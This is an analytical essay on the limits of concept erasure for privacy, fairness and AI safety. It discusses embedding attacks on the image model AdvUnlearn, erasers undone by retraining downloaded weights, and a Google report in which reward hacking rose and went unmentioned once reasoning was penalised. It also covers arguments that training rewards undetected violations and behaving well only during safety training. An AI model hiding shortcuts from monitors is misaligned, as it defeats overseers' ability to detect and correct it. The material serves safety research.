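If all three premises are true, it doesn't matter what the vectors contain. The first premise is false when the developer shares the vectors. It is also easy to misapply, because a model that is prevented from mentioning a concept can still use it. For example, a hiring tool that never mentions gender can still reject applicants because they are women.

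Whether the second premise holds depends on which inputs the interface accepts. Against AdvUnlearn, an image model trained to resist hostile prompts, searching for text prompts that produce nudity almost never worked, but learned embeddings produced it in about two thirds of attempts. A service can block the embedding attack by accepting only text.

The third premise is plausible for a hosted model, and it makes failures of the second easier to repair. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, lists training, safeguards that act while the model runs, monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts. A host can therefore respond to a successful attack by changing a filter or closing an account, but neither is possible once somebody has downloaded the weights.

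### Matching guarantees to problems

| Problem | Reader | Guarantee needed | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing embeddings without a private attribute | A recipient with some labels and any probe | Independence from the attribute among people with the same task label | Some nonlinear erasers bring particular probes close to guessing; no proof for real data |
| A classifier that should not use gender | A fixed final layer | Equal treatment within each profession, measured on the decisions | LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 while the classifier stayed fixed |
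| Misuse through a hosted model | A user who searches for prompts | No accepted prompt produces the harmful output | Training against hostile prompts stops most known text attacks; no proof |
| Misuse of downloadable weights | Anyone who can retrain the model | The weights do not contain the knowledge | Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining |
| A model that should not act on a concept | Its own later layers | Independence across all tokens and paths, within relevant groups and on new inputs | Scrubbing removes linear traces from layer inputs; nothing close to the full guarantee |

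Sharing embeddings is the safety problem that best fits a theorem about a population, because the recipient cannot choose the inputs. In the threat model of He and colleagues, a hospital keeps its X-rays and releases only the edited vectors. The attacker may be another hospital in the same project. It knows from its own records which of its patients had a chest tube, and it can train any kind of model to infer this for the other patients. Linear guardedness is too weak against this attacker, and independence over all patients is the wrong target if the recipient also knows the diagnosis.

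An eraser cannot hide what the diagnosis itself reveals. Let β be the difference in the rate of collapsed lungs between patients with and without a tube. Knowing only the diagnosis gives an AUROC of ½ + |β|/2 for predicting the tube, or 0.75 when β is 0.5. If an attack on the vectors does better than this, it proves that they leak something more, but a lower score does not prove that they are safe. The hospital also cannot take the vectors back once it releases them, so the recipient can try again next year with a better probe. If the recipient needs only a diagnosis, the hospital could send a predicted yes or no instead of a vector with hundreds of numbers.

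The classifier problem is easier because the developer controls which classifier reads the representations. Linear guardedness does not ensure equal treatment within each profession, but the developer can measure the classifier's decisions in each one without knowing what other probes could find. The developer needs to measure again after any retraining, because retraining reversed most of LEACE's improvement.

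Users can't switch off an eraser in a hosted model, which is an advantage over using one elsewhere. But a guarantee about averages doesn't cover prompts that users find by searching for ways past the eraser, and erasing a topic label may not remove the knowledge. The developer therefore has to rely on attack tests that give the tester at least as much access as a real user.

If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can delete an eraser that runs as a separate step. A developer can make an affine eraser harder to spot by merging it into the next layer. If that layer computes Wx + c and the eraser outputs Px + b, the merged layer has weights WP and constant Wb + c. For example, if the eraser sets x₁ to zero and the next layer computes 3x₁ + x₂, the merged layer computes just x₂. No separate eraser remains to delete, but the earlier layers still produce x₁, and retraining could restore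 its weight of 3. A guarantee about the erased representation X′ is therefore of little use against someone who can compute the original X, so filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, suits this problem better.

### When the model itself should not act on a concept

The hardest problem is stopping a model from acting on something it represents, such as an opportunity to cheat. Training pressure on what the model writes can leave the behaviour in place. Google found this with reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon report.

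Google analysed a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These figures imply that most of the drop in vocabulary did not come from the model taking fewer shortcuts. If 26% more signs of hacking means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for such terms would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

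In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking, which might have increased during training anyway. Google measured text and solutions, not internal vectors, so the result concerns suppression and doesn't show how an eraser would have performed. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. If so, Gemini models may be especially prone to this problem.

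*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such results. Suppose breaking a rule earns a model 10 extra points, and a monitor catches 10% of violations and deducts 50 points for each one caught. A violation then gains 5 points on average, so training encourages it. If the monitor catches 30%, a violation loses 5 points on average, and training can raise the reward either by making violations rarer or by making them harder to detect. Baum argues that more training can therefore make a model less safe, and that a better monitor helps without removing the incentive. The argument is theoretical, but it fits what Google saw.

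A penalty on a probe's output would create the same incentive. Networks trained against a gender classifier learned to defeat that classifier, but a new one could still detect gender. Fitting an eraser to a frozen model avoids this because the model does not adapt to the eraser.

Baum also raises the problem that a model that can distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. Erasure might help, because if every representation were independent of the label "this is safety training", the model could not base its behaviour on that label. But the two kinds of training differ in subject, wording and length, and an eraser that hides the label must also hide these differences. The guarantee also would not automatically extend to situations outside the training data, where the model's behaviour matters most.

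The developer also has to erase the right concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that most current methods can't separate correlated concepts. It gives the example of a researcher who looks for honesty by comparing a model's vectors when it is told to be honest and when it is told to lie. In a model that is trying to deceive, the difference might instead represent what the human wants to hear, so erasing it would leave the deception in place.

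Even an eraser aimed at the right concept can make a model harder to supervise. If a developer erases signs of shortcut-taking from the vectors, any probe that monitors those vectors can no longer detect them. If later layers can still use a trace that the probe can't read, the shortcuts will continue without a warning, much as they did in Google's training run.
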